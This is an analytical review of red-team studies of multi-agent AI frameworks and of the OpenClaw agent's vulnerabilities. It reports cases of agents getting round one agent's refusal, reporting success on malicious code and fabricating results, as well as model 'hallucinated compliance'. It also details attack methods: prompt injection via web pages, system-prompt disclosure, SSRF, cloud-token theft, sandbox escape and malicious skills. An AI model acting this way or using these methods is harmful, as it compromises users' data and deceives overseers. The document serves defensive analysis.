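The assistant has three agents. An orchestrator talks to the customer, passes tasks to the other two agents and combines their answers. A news agent can search Google and read web pages. A stock agent can look up share prices, read and change portfolios in a database, and run Python code to draw charts. The testers filled the database with invented customers and transactions. They began every attack in a fresh session, so none relied on the gradual change of subject that had worked for Lakera. In eight of the nine attacks, the attacker was a customer.

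Three attacks revealed which agents the system contained, what instructions they had and what inputs their tools accepted. Such descriptions often include the folder that the code interpreter uses for its files. An orchestrator needs information about the other agents to assign them work, so the testers asked it directly and told it not to pass the question on. On AutoGen, the orchestrator reaches the other agents through tools whose names share a prefix, and the testers identified the agents by asking about those tools. Customers cannot address the news and stock agents directly, but the orchestrator usually forwards a request to the agent it mentions, so the testers named the agent they wanted to reach.

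The web reader would fetch any address, including those on the private network where the assistant ran. When the testers asked for the "news" at such an address, the orchestrator sent the task to the news agent, and the reader returned a page from an internal server. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a trusted server to send a request. An attacker could use the same method to scan the network for other machines.

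Two attacks stole credentials through the code interpreter, which ran inside a container, a common form of sandbox. Developers often connect a folder on the host machine to the container so that they can exchange files with the interpreter. In the first attack, the testers had the stock agent run a script that searched this folder for credentials. They asked for the results in encoded form, because most leading models decline to output anything that looks like a secret. In the second, the script queried the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud provider gives each virtual machine information about itself. The response contained an access token for the machine's service account, which an attacker could use to impersonate the agent to other cloud services. Neither script had to break out of the container, because the developer had left the folder and the network connection accessible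 from inside it.

The tool for viewing transactions had a SQL injection flaw. The testers told the agent to call it with a fragment of SQL as input, and the tool returned rows from a table of every customer's transactions. They limited the result to 20 rows to fit in the model's output. The language model mainly passed the input to the tool, where a parameterised query would have blocked the attack whatever the input was.

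The attack through a web page harmed a customer who had done nothing unusual. The attacker planted instructions in a page that the assistant's customers were likely to visit. When the news agent read the page, the instructions directed it to continue at an address the attacker controlled and to attach a summary of the conversation to that address. The web reader made the request, which sent the summary to the attacker's server. The attacker has to know the web reader's name and input format, which the disclosure attacks can supply.

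### Another customer's transaction

The remaining attack did not use injection. The stock agent has a tool that takes a transaction's ID number and returns the transaction. Suppose a customer asks to see a transaction and gives the ID of one that belongs to someone else. The orchestrator sends the request to the stock agent, whose model calls the lookup tool with that ID. The tool returns the matching row from the database, and the customer sees the other person's transaction.

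The attack worked because the tool's code never compared the owner of the record with the customer making the request. Security engineers call this flaw broken object-level authorization, or BOLA, and it affects ordinary web applications too. The customer wrote nothing that overrides an instruction, the model chose the right tool and gave it a valid number, and the database ran the intended query. The tool needs to take the customer's identity from the login, because anything the model supplies may repeat what the customer typed.

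Content filtering would not help much against this attack because the request looks ordinary. A stricter system prompt would not help much either, because an ID alone does not show whose transaction it is. Unit 42 accordingly recommends only scanning the tool for vulnerabilities, while it recommends both stricter prompts and content filtering for each of the other eight attacks. It still lists prompt injection among the threats in this case, although it explains that the attack needs no specially crafted payload.

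The case is also hard to score by refusal rate, because looking up a transaction by its ID is the agent's job and even a more cautious model would have no good reason to decline. To recognise the breach, a tester would have to know whose record the agent returned.

### What Unit 42's conclusion covers

Unit 42 emphasises that neither CrewAI nor AutoGen is inherently vulnerable. It attributes the attacks to insecure design, misconfiguration, unsafe tools and the models' limited resistance to prompt injection. The experiment supports this for the faults it included. Both versions of the application used the same tools, so a lookup without an ownership check or a database tool open to SQL injection behaves the same way under either framework. Neither framework, as the testers had set it up, prevented a faulty tool from doing damage.

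The experiment could not show that the frameworks' own code is free of flaws, which would require a source-code audit. The framework and the application are also harder to separate than the conclusion implies. CrewAI supplies the ready-made web reader that fetched internal pages. Unit 42 counts the reader's unrestricted network access as a fault in how developers integrate tools, but one could also expect CrewAI to ship a reader that refuses private addresses by default.

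The article doesn't name the model or say how many attacks were tried and how many succeeded, so it shows that these attacks can work on both frameworks but not how often they do. Unit 42 published its code and datasets, along with "reinforced" prompts that limit what each agent may do and disclose, but it reports no results for the reinforced version. The article's advice on filtering calls for some caution because Palo Alto Networks sells content filtering for AI applications and the article recommends its products by name.

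### The university system

Nguyen and Husain, of Cal Poly Pomona, built a student information system with an orchestrator agent and six specialist agents for academic advising, finance, registration, careers, student support and campus information. The database held invented records, and every agent could run Python code in a container. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Amazon's Nova Pro. They ran 13 attacks on each model under both CrewAI and AutoGen, for a total of 130 tests. Newer models have superseded all five models, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would behave.

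Seven attacks were requests for descriptions of the agents, their instructions or their tools. The others targeted an internal web address, a cloud access token, secrets in files, the database, one student's record and, through text planted in a news article, the conversation itself. Most of the attacks closely follow Unit 42's. The planted text still promises more analysis of Tesla, which fits an investment assistant better than a university one.

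### Handoff and central delegation

The two versions of the system pass work between agents differently. The AutoGen version uses handoffs, and its orchestrator has a transfer tool for each specialist. When a student asks about her grades, the orchestrator calls the tool for the advising agent, which takes over the conversation with its full history and replies to the student. The advising agent keeps control until it finishes or transfers the conversation, either back to the orchestrator or directly to another specialist.

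The CrewAI version uses central delegation, in which the orchestrator handles the conversation throughout. It writes a description of the subtask, sends it to a specialist agent, receives a result and composes the reply. The specialists never communicate with each other.

After a handoff, a specialist sees the attacker's own words, but under delegation it may see only the orchestrator's version, which can omit the parts that would have looked suspicious. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the assumption behind each design. CrewAI's delegation depends on task descriptions that accurately convey the scope of the subtask, and its workers accept those descriptions as legitimate. AutoGen's conversations depend on agents interpreting one another's language correctly. An attacker can try to violate either assumption.

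Nguyen and Husain think these differences explain why their AutoGen agents refused more. The model must choose to make each handoff, so it has a chance to refuse. The full history helps a specialist recognise an attack. An attacker who has fooled CrewAI's orchestrator can send harmful tasks to every specialist, whereas on AutoGen the attacker may have to fool several agents separately.

### 34 refusals against 20

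The AutoGen agents rejected 34 of 65 attacks and the CrewAI agents rejected 20, a difference of 14 tests. Nguyen and Husain describe the AutoGen rate as nearly double the other, although it is 1.7 times as high. Their results for individual attacks show where the difference arose:

| What the attack sought | Successes on AutoGen | Successes on CrewAI |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of agents, instructions and tools | 19 of 35 | 28 of 35 |
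| Requests to internal, cloud or attacker-controlled addresses | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Secrets in files | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Database rows through SQL injection | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| One student's record | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All attacks | 31 of 65 | 45 of 65 |

More than half of the tests, and nine of the 14 extra successes on CrewAI, concern descriptions of the system. The refusal rate gives a request for a list of agents' names the same weight as an attempt to steal a cloud token. The paper reports a success rate of about 60% for SSRF attacks on both frameworks, but its own results give 40% for AutoGen.

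The paper reports a single outcome for each combination of attack, model and framework, and mentions no repeated runs. A model can refuse a request once and carry it out the next time, so any of the 130 results might change on a second try. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole difference between the frameworks, because every attack that succeeded on AutoGen also succeeded with the same model on CrewAI. If chance alone had decided the outcomes, some attacks should have succeeded only on AutoGen.

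Grok 2 and Nova Pro account for most of the gap, with six and four of the extra successful attacks on CrewAI, respectively. The other three models together rejected 18 of 39 attacks on AutoGen and 14 of 39 on CrewAI. Grok 2 and Nova Pro each rejected eight of 13 attacks on AutoGen, the best result of any combination of model and framework, but Grok 2 rejected only two of 13 on CrewAI, the worst result. Ranking the models by their average over both frameworks hides this difference. The paper's claim that even the best configurations rejected only 46% of attacks is wrong, because 46% is Nova Pro's average over both frameworks and the best configurations rejected 62%.

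The wording of the attacks could explain much of the difference. Nguyen and Husain describe their prompts as identical across models and frameworks, but the printed prompts match across frameworks for only two attacks, the requests for an internal web page and for a student's record. Twelve of the 14 extra successes come from the other 11 attacks. To get the campus news agent's instructions, for example, the researchers told the CrewAI orchestrator to forward the question and return the answer unaltered, while on AutoGen they only asked for details about that agent. In another attack, they asked the CrewAI orchestrator about its own tools, but on AutoGen they asked about the advising agent's tools.

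Prompts need some tailoring when two frameworks route requests differently, and Unit 42 tailored its prompts too. This did little harm in Unit 42's study, which tested only whether each attack could work. In a comparison of success rates, however, a lower rate on one framework could result from either a weaker prompt or a stronger framework. On the two attacks with identical wording, five of ten tests succeeded on AutoGen and seven of ten on CrewAI, which is too little data to show whether one framework resists attacks better.

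Handoff and delegation also cannot explain all the results. Three of the extra successes on CrewAI come from attacks that questioned only the orchestrator and told it not to involve any other agent, so no handoff or delegation should have occurred. A CrewAI orchestrator's model also has a chance to refuse when it decides whether to delegate. Each attack was a single request, so the AutoGen specialists had little history from which to recognise a pattern. To test their explanation, the researchers would have needed to change the routing within one framework, keep the prompts the same, and record which agent refused.

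The differences between the models are even smaller. Nova Pro ranked first with 12 rejections out of 26, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o with 11 each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 with 10 each. With two fewer rejections, Nova Pro would have tied for last.

### Refused, blocked or invented

Nguyen and Husain sort every outcome into "success" or "rejected", and they define both terms broadly. Successes include attempts that went only part of the way or that an outside safeguard then blocked. Rejections include explicit refusals, claims that the agent lacks the ability, and cases in which agents passed a request around without getting anywhere. The "refusal rate" is therefore the share of tests that the researchers did not score as a success. They conclude from an overall refusal rate of 41.5% that more than half of the malicious prompts succeeded, but this holds only under their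 definitions.

Seventeen of the 76 successful attacks could not have produced what the attacker wanted. By the paper's account, the internal web address did not exist, the files contained no secrets, and the system did not run on Google Cloud, so it had no Google token to steal. In one of these attacks, Grok 2 on CrewAI wrote and ran code to request the token and received a network error. Nguyen and Husain say that the attack would have obtained the token on Google Cloud. The attempt shows that the model can be made to run such code, but the researchers also say that their containers restricted network access, and a rule blocking the metadata address would have stopped the code.

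The results for SQL injection are similar. Four tests count as successes, although the paper states that all the database tools used parameterised queries, so the agents may have passed on the malicious input without getting any extra rows. The uncertainty is greater because one of the paper's categories of defence covers cases where the model accepts a task and the framework's validation then blocks the tool call, but under the paper's scoring rule a blocked attempt can also count as a success.

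Some of the rejections are doubtful for other reasons. In one refusal that the paper reproduces, the testers had typed the internal address in "defanged" form, with brackets around a dot, which security researchers do so that nobody opens a dangerous link by accident. The AutoGen agent cited the brackets as a possible security concern, but an actual attacker would not include them.

Nguyen and Husain use the term "hallucinated compliance" for cases in which a model makes up a result instead of refusing or carrying out the request. Grok 2 on CrewAI invented the page's HTML when asked to fetch the internal page, and returned an encoded string that decoded to "Hello world!" when asked to search for secrets. Nguyen and Husain present this as a new defensive behaviour that is hard to classify, yet they count both attacks on this model as successful in their table of results.

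The researchers suggest that such fabrication could be seen as passive defence, because the attacker gets no real data. But an operator could not rely on it for protection, because the model may fabricate for the same reason that it invents other facts, and in the cloud token attack the same model ran the code. Fabrication can also mislead testers, as Milliman's travel assistant may have done when it confirmed a free night.

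In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) avoided this problem by measuring refusals and successes separately. They modified the agent that runs code so that it wrote a unique string to a file when it would have run the attacker's program. When asked directly to run malicious code, systems using GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. In the remaining 28% of cases, they made an error, removed the harmful part or did something else. Systems using Gemini 1.5 Pro never refused but ran the code only 37% of the time.

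One agent's refusal may also fail to protect the whole system. In one AutoGen run that Triedman and colleagues describe, the coding agent declined to write a harmful script. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent noted in its code that the program was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the program. A tester who searched the logs for refusals or warnings could have scored these runs as safe.

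### Attack 12, which asks for legitimate data

One of Nguyen and Husain's 13 attacks simply asks for the details of a student with a given ID number. They describe it as a baseline test that requests legitimate data, meant to verify access controls before they try anything more aggressive. But they include it in the totals, counting an answer as a successful attack and a refusal as a successful defense.

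Whether the agent should have answered depends on who asked. It should answer the student whose ID it is or a member of staff with permission, but answering anyone else would be the same failure as the stranger's transaction in Unit 42's test. The paper does not say who the requester was supposed to be. It describes functions that take the student's ID as their main input and does not mention checking that ID against a login, so the system may well have had the flaw that Unit 42 demonstrated. If so, the result would reveal a fault in the tools, whichever model or framework declined the request.

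Attack 12 accounts for three of the rejections on AutoGen and two of those on CrewAI. Excluding it barely changes the comparison of frameworks, leaving 31 rejections out of 60 on AutoGen and 18 out of 60 on CrewAI, but it does change the ranking of the models. Nova Pro stays first with 11 rejections out of 24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, which had tied for last, have 10 each and move ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which have nine each. Gemini and GPT-4o had ranked higher because they rejected attack 12 on both frameworks, though it may have been a legitimate request.

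### A chat comparison that Unit 42's article lacks

Nguyen and Husain start from a finding they attribute to Unit 42, that ChatGPT-4o tested as an agent carried out attacks it consistently refused in ordinary chat. Unit 42's article contains no such comparison. It names no model and reports no tests in chat mode. Its closest remark is that most leading models have safeguards against printing secrets.

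Nguyen and Husain did not run chat-only tests either, so neither study measures whether access to tools makes a model less careful. The idea is plausible, because an agent often receives a harmful request as one routine subtask among others.

### Whether the two studies conflict

By Nguyen and Husain's scoring, each of the 13 attacks succeeded on both frameworks with at least one model, as one would expect from Unit 42's conclusion. Unit 42 tested whether an attack could work on each framework, while Nguyen and Husain measured how often a single attempt succeeded. An attack could take one try on CrewAI and several on AutoGen and still depend on faults that both versions of the application share.

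The studies do conflict in their advice to developers. Nguyen and Husain treat the choice of framework as a security decision, while Unit 42 recommends repairing the tools and configuration whatever the framework. Results from Triedman and colleagues are evidence against a general preference for AutoGen. In their main attack, a file or web page imitates an error message. The agent that reads it passes the message on as its own report, and the orchestrator follows the false advice and has the attacker's code run. Standard indirect injections almost never got the code to run in their tests.

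The researchers tried the attack on CrewAI and on three of AutoGen's ways of coordinating agents, with ten runs of each variant. When the false message came from a web page, systems using GPT-4o ran the code in 62% of runs on CrewAI and in 58%, 65% and 73% of runs on the three AutoGen setups. With GPT-4o mini, the rate was 43% on CrewAI and between 88% and 100% on AutoGen. Across attacks through web pages and local files, CrewAI had the lower rate in 10 of 12 comparisons.

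This result shows that "AutoGen" covers several designs, and that the ranking of the two frameworks can reverse when the attack and the design change. It does not establish that CrewAI is the safer framework, because the researchers adjusted their instructions slightly for each system and did not test the handoff pattern that Nguyen and Husain used on AutoGen.

### Later tests and AutoGen's present status

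Nobody appears to have repeated the 130 tests with newer models. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest follow-up. It reports 12 experiments on the frameworks AutoGen, LangChain and LangGraph, and on OpenClaw, an open-source agent with its own runtime. The experiments left out CrewAI and used only GPT-4o mini, which is itself out of date.

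Unlike Nguyen and Husain, they recorded attempts and consequences separately. In one experiment, the injected instructions described opening a protected file as part of writing a complete summary. The agents on LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw opened the file, but none revealed the secret in its answer. All three attacks would count as successes under Nguyen and Husain's rule, but none would under a rule that required disclosure.

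The AutoGen agent did not open the file, which favours the framework. In another experiment, however, the testers inserted false claims into the conversation history, and the AutoGen version repeated them in 92.8% of its responses. This was the highest rate of the four, and OpenClaw's was the lowest at 66.9%. Lazer and colleagues conclude that their results describe the configurations they tested and do not establish that any framework is intrinsically more secure.

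In one of their experiments, an attacker used a project summary to hide a request to read a protected file, and claimed administrative authority for the request. One agent delegated the request as a task to another agent that had permission to read files. On all four frameworks, the second agent obeyed and disclosed the secret. When the researchers added a check on whether the first agent had the right to delegate such a task, the attack failed on all four. They had to build that check into each application with whatever means the framework offered, as Unit 42's account of the problem would predict.

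Developers now have less reason to choose AutoGen for new work, whatever its refusal rate. Its last feature release, version 0.7.5, came out on 30 September 2025, and Microsoft put the framework into maintenance mode two days later, according to Atlan's *What Is AutoGen*. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* quotes Microsoft's promise to keep providing bug fixes and security patches but not new features. Nguyen and Husain, who preferred AutoGen, published about two months later and did not mention the change.

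Microsoft now describes *AutoGen* as community managed on its project page and directs new users to Microsoft Agent Framework, which combines ideas from AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft framework. Microsoft (2026) declared version 1.0 of Agent Framework ready for production in April 2026. None of these studies tested it, so a team that migrates cannot assume that AutoGen's refusals or failures will carry over.

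## Vulnerabilities found in OpenClaw's code

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can read and write files, operate a web browser, send email and run commands. Unit 42's test of CrewAI and AutoGen did not establish whether the frameworks' own code had flaws. Companies, university researchers and volunteers have searched OpenClaw's code for such flaws, and by the end of April 2026 the project had published 535 security advisories.

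Peter Steinberger started the project in Vienna in November 2025 as a weekend experiment called Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and it became OpenClaw on 29 January. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported more than 85,000 stars within about a week on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest more than use. By 26 August the project had about 388,000 stars, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

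In February Steinberger joined OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a foundation would hold OpenClaw and OpenAI would keep supporting it, as Mijares Torres reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026). According to Steinberger's post on the OpenClaw website, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, most maintainers have day jobs elsewhere, the foundation employs a few people, and Tencent has added full-time maintainers.

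### How a message becomes a command

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) trace a request through OpenClaw in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*. A message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that connects OpenClaw to one messaging platform. The adapter checks whether the sender is on an allowlist, the operator's list of people who may talk to the agent. It then passes the message to the gateway, a server that connects all the other parts and requires a secret token from each program that connects to it.

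The gateway passes the message to the agent runtime, which adds the conversation so far, stored notes and the instructions of any installed skills, then sends everything to a language model. A skill is a folder containing a plain-language instruction file, and sometimes scripts, for a task. Users can download skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry. OpenClaw gives a skill's text the same trust as the operator's instructions.

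When the model outputs a command to run, the gateway forwards it to a separate process on the user's machine. That process checks the command against a list of approved ones, checks whether the user has given permission, and runs it. If sandboxing is on, the command runs in a Docker container. Otherwise it runs directly on the machine, with full access to files and other programs. Operators also give the agent keys to email, messaging accounts and company systems, so a flaw in any of these steps can expose those as well as the user's machine.

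### Where 470 advisories fall

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University collected 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The advisories came in three waves: 73 by 16 February, 150 more by the end of that month, and 247 after that. For selected cases, the researchers compared the code before and after the fix to identify the flaw.

Suwansathit and colleagues classify the flaws by where in the system an attacker can interact with OpenClaw and by the stage of the attack. The six stages are getting content into the system, misleading the model, making the agent act, obtaining credentials, gaining higher privileges and doing the final damage. Five come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They added the stage of misleading the model because a policy check can examine only the resulting tool call, which can look ordinary.

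| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories, February 2026 | Advisories, 15 April 2026 | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command approval | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox container | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's input | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and messages between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |

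The gateway and the channel adapters, which control who may give the agent orders, account for just over half of the advisories. Only 11 advisories concern the model's input, although testers easily inject prompts into other agents. An advisory requires a defect that a new release can fix, such as one reported among the 11, in which OpenClaw copied a Slack channel's description into the system prompt. No release could fix a model's general tendency to follow planted text, so advisory counts will understate the risk of prompt injection.

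The second axis has no counts because Suwansathit and colleagues judged from the design at which stages an attacker could use each part. Some of their analysis of causes also covers only the February set. For instance, their account of the channel adapters covers 35 advisories, but the total had since reached 119, so the later ones may have other causes.

### Two chains of flaws

Suwansathit and colleagues reconstruct one attack that crosses several layers. Some of the agent's tools accepted the address of the gateway to connect to, and OpenClaw did not check it. Anyone who could influence a tool call, for instance through text on a web page, could supply the address of their own server. OpenClaw would then contact that server and send it the gateway's secret token during the opening exchange.

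With the token, the attacker could join the real gateway as an operator. The gateway relayed a set of system commands to the user's machine, including one that edited the list of approved programs. The attacker could add a program to this list, and the agent's next command could then run it with the user's full privileges. The attack worked because the gateway code relied on tools to supply a safe address, and because anyone allowed to run commands could also edit the approval list. The maintainers restricted tools to known gateway addresses and removed the approval commands from the relayed set.

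The paper counts three advisories in this chain but cites two, which cover three code changes. It also describes the attack as unauthenticated, which is true of the attacker's starting position, but the attacker still has to get the agent to make the first tool call. A related flaw required only that the victim visit a malicious web page. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the page could extract the token and use the victim's browser to reach the gateway, even if the gateway accepted connections only from the same machine. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, before it was disclosed on 3 February.

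*Claw Chain* (2026), by the data security company Cyera, describes four more flaws, which Cyera reported to the maintainers in April and published on 15 May. An attacker must first run code inside OpenShell, a sandbox that OpenClaw can use, through a malicious plugin or an injected prompt. Two of the flaws then expose files and credentials outside the sandbox. A third lets a local program claim to act for the agent's owner, because OpenClaw accepted a label that the program itself supplied. The fourth lets the attacker write outside the sandbox and leave a backdoor there.

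Cyera says an attacker can use several of these flaws in parallel from the same foothold, so they form a looser "chain" than the gateway flaws, where each step depends on the one before it. Cyera scores the write flaw at 9.6 out of 10, and The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) lists both that score and a second one of 6.3. Version 2026.4.22 fixes all four flaws, according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*.

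Cyera also reports that in May 2026 the search engine Shodan found about 65,000 OpenClaw servers that anyone could reach from the internet, while ZoomEye found about 180,000. Neither figure shows how many still ran a vulnerable version. Private installations could also be attacked, since an attacker could gain a foothold through anything the agent read or installed. The two flaws that crossed the sandbox boundary mattered only to users who had turned sandboxing on, because without it there was no boundary to cross.

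### What a chat test would miss

Many of OpenClaw's flaws would leave no trace in the agent's replies or tool calls, and some are in code that runs before the model receives any input.

AISLE, a company whose software searches code for vulnerabilities automatically, reported 15 of the 73 advisories that OpenClaw had published by about 16 February, according to *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* by its co-founder Stanislav Fort. The most serious was a faulty identity check in an extension for voice calls. The operator lists the telephone numbers that may reach the agent, but the code compared only the ends of numbers and also accepted callers who had no number. An anonymous caller could therefore use the agent and its tools. A tester chatting from an approved account would not have found this flaw.

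Other adapters trusted names that anybody can change. Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each user a permanent identifier and a display name, and OpenClaw accepted either as proof of identity. A stranger who took an approved person's display name could therefore command the agent. Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories with this cause across Telegram, Discord, Google Chat and other platforms. For Telegram, one of the project's automated tests checked that OpenClaw accepted a sender with a matching username. The fix reversed that test's expected result. It also included a tool that replaces the usernames in old allowlists with permanent numbers, so that legitimate contacts would not be locked out.

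Command parsing is harder to test through conversation. OpenClaw's approval step reads a command's text to work out which program it will start. The shell that runs the command interprets that text by its own rules, and where the two interpretations differ, a command can pass the check and do something else. The maintainers fixed three such differences between 22 and 24 February. In one, the shell joined text across a line break and ran a nested command that the check had overlooked. In another, a single approval of BusyBox, a program that bundles many small tools, including a shell, could cover every later command run through it. In the third, the check blocked a dangerous option by its full name, but the tool also accepted an abbreviation.

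A chat tester would have to get the model to write one of these exact commands, and even then might notice only that no approval request appeared. Someone reading the code can see that the check compares text and can look for all the ways the shell might interpret that text differently. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running approved programs directly, without a shell, which would prevent all such mismatches.

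File races also depend on timing. After a program checks that a path leads to a permitted file, but before it opens the file, an attacker replaces the file with a link to a different one. The program then opens a file it never checked. The read and write flaws that Cyera found in OpenShell work this way. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) describes a similar mistake with a longer gap between the check and the use. OpenClaw recorded that a user had approved a script, then ran it without checking whether it had changed. The institute calls this flaw high-severity in its text, but its table rates the only authorization bypass it found in OpenClaw as Medium.

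OpenClaw passed the settings for its sandbox, a Docker container, to Docker without checking them. Some settings connect the container to the host's network or to the channel that controls Docker itself, and an agent inside could then escape. An attacker would first need to change the settings, perhaps with a malicious plugin, so testing an agent with ordinary settings would not have revealed the flaw. The fix added 691 lines and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude from this that the sandbox's isolation had previously depended on Docker's defaults.

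An audit of OpenClaw's code can miss an attack that consists entirely of text. A ClawHub skill called yahoofinance included instructions for downloading a supposedly required helper program, which was malware. The agent relayed the instructions with the same authority as its other output, and the user then ran the program outside every check that OpenClaw applies to commands. Suwansathit and colleagues write that the malware ran "entirely within the LLM context", but by their own account the attack worked only after the user ran the download.

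### One in four skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, measured how common risky skills are. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short entries, non-English skills and those whose source had disappeared. They flagged 26.1% of these as containing at least one vulnerability. The study does not cover ClawHub, so the figure is not an estimate for OpenClaw's skills. But skills for other agents, such as Claude Code, also consist of plain-language instructions with optional scripts.

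The researchers' tool, SkillScan, first searched each skill's code and instructions for suspicious patterns, such as reading passwords or running a downloaded script. Another scanner looked for hidden text and stored secrets. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then assessed the 12,847 skills flagged by either scanner, and 8,126 remained on the final list. To check the tool, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. SkillScan caught 52 of the 63 they considered vulnerable and wrongly flagged eight others. Allowing for such errors and for variation in the model's output between runs, Liu and colleagues estimate that between 23% and 30% of skills are vulnerable.

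The overall rate depends heavily on how Liu and colleagues define a vulnerability. Their definition covers malware, careless code and anything that could enable harm, including a skill that does not fix the versions of the packages it installs. They report that 5.2% of skills show high-severity patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent, but that group includes skills that download and run a script from the web, as many legitimate installers do. Security testing tools also look dangerous, and excluding them lowers the overall rate to 24.8%. The rate could also be too low, because Liu and colleagues had to drop 7,353 skills whose source had vanished, and marketplaces may have deleted some of those for being malicious.

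Skills with scripts were vulnerable more often than those with instructions alone. The odds ratio was 2.12, which at these rates means they were roughly 1.7 times as likely to be vulnerable, not 2.12 times, as the paper states.

ClawHub has had both attacks and false alarms. The 360 institute mentions a large campaign of poisoned skills in February, known as Claw Havoc. Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw site that the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month, and that about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious.

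### Flaws in products derived from OpenClaw

The 360 institute, part of a Chinese security company, used its own AI agent to look for vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and ten products modelled on it. On 19 May 2026 it reported 23 vulnerabilities, four in OpenClaw and 19 in the other products. The two rated Critical were both in CoPaw, one of the ten other products.

Some of these products include OpenClaw's code. One business product contained an old version with a known flaw. After one user logged in from a private network address, OpenClaw treated every later request from that address as authorised. The maker of such a product has to wait for OpenClaw's fix, then package, test and distribute it, and customers remain exposed in the meantime.

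Other developers wrote their own code and repeated OpenClaw's mistakes. One blocked requests to internal addresses but, as OpenClaw had, missed an alternative way of writing them. New defences sometimes failed too. Another developer protected an assistant with a six-digit pairing code and limited how often each client could guess. But the server identified clients by a label the clients supplied, so an attacker could pose as many clients and try all million codes. A third developer's product scanned every skill before use but let users overwrite a scanned skill by restoring a backup.

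### Poor code or close scrutiny?

The counts published in the first half of 2026 look contradictory because they measure different things:

| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 16 February | 73 | Advisories published so far, according to Fort |
| 15 April | 470 | Advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified |
| 30 April | 1,309 | All reports since 10 January, of which OpenClaw had published 535 |
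| 15 May | 4 | Linked flaws that Cyera found |
| 19 May | 23 | Flaws that the 360 Vulnerability Research Institute found, four of them in OpenClaw |

The first two counts apparently come from the same series at different dates, since the first wave in the Texas A&M study also ends at 73 on 16 February. Outsiders can see only published advisories, which would explain why the study's count of 470 is close to the 535 published two weeks later and far below the 1,309 reports. Cyera and the 360 institute counted only their own discoveries. Adding these numbers would count some flaws twice and include flaws in other products.

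Steinberger attributes the number of reports mostly to attention. He writes that every catalogued vulnerability in OpenClaw is a "career trophy", and that the maintainers closed 746 of the 1,309 reports as invalid. They published 14 of the 109 reports marked critical and rejected the rest. He says many of the rejected reports complained that the agent runs commands or that plugins execute code, which they are designed to do. The maintainers judged the reports under a policy they had written, so a stricter judge might have accepted more. But the incentive he describes is real. Vincent Koc, now the foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that he turned to security because Steinberger had been ignoring him. An account in his name is second on Fort's list of contributors, with nine advisories.

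Fort's list also conflicts with two descriptions of that early period. Suwansathit and colleagues call the first 73 advisories a coordinated audit, but the credits go to many people with no evident connection to one another. Fort writes that very few people were auditing OpenClaw, but most of the advisories on his list came from outside his company.

Attention can explain the large number of reports, but not why so many of the valid ones have the same cause. Developers repeated the mistake of trusting changeable names on one platform after another, and Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all 13 resulting advisories. The 360 institute blames "vibe coding", in which an AI model writes much of the code and the developer focuses on getting features to work. The repetition also inflates the count, since these advisories all came from one poor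 design decision.

A fair comparison would give the same auditors equal time with OpenClaw and a similar agent that few people have examined. The 360 institute came closest by using one tool on 11 products. It found seven flaws in Nanobot, a much less prominent assistant, and four in OpenClaw. By then other researchers had already found hundreds in OpenClaw, and the products differ in size, so these counts do not show which has the better code.

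### The maintainers' response

OpenClaw's security policy assumes that each agent has one trusted user. Anyone else who can talk to the agent shares its access to tools, and the maintainers regard this as part of the design. This lets them reject many security reports quickly. It also means that the design does not cover companies that use one agent to serve many customers.

OpenClaw's developers also made broader changes to the code than fixing individual vulnerabilities. Steinberger writes that they moved functions out of the core into plugins, which leaves fewer outside packages that an attacker could compromise. They replaced stored passwords with references to keep the passwords out of prompts and logs. Suwansathit and colleagues write that messages between agents used to look as if the user had written them, so an attacker who controlled one agent could give orders to another. Each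 of these messages now carries a record of where it came from.

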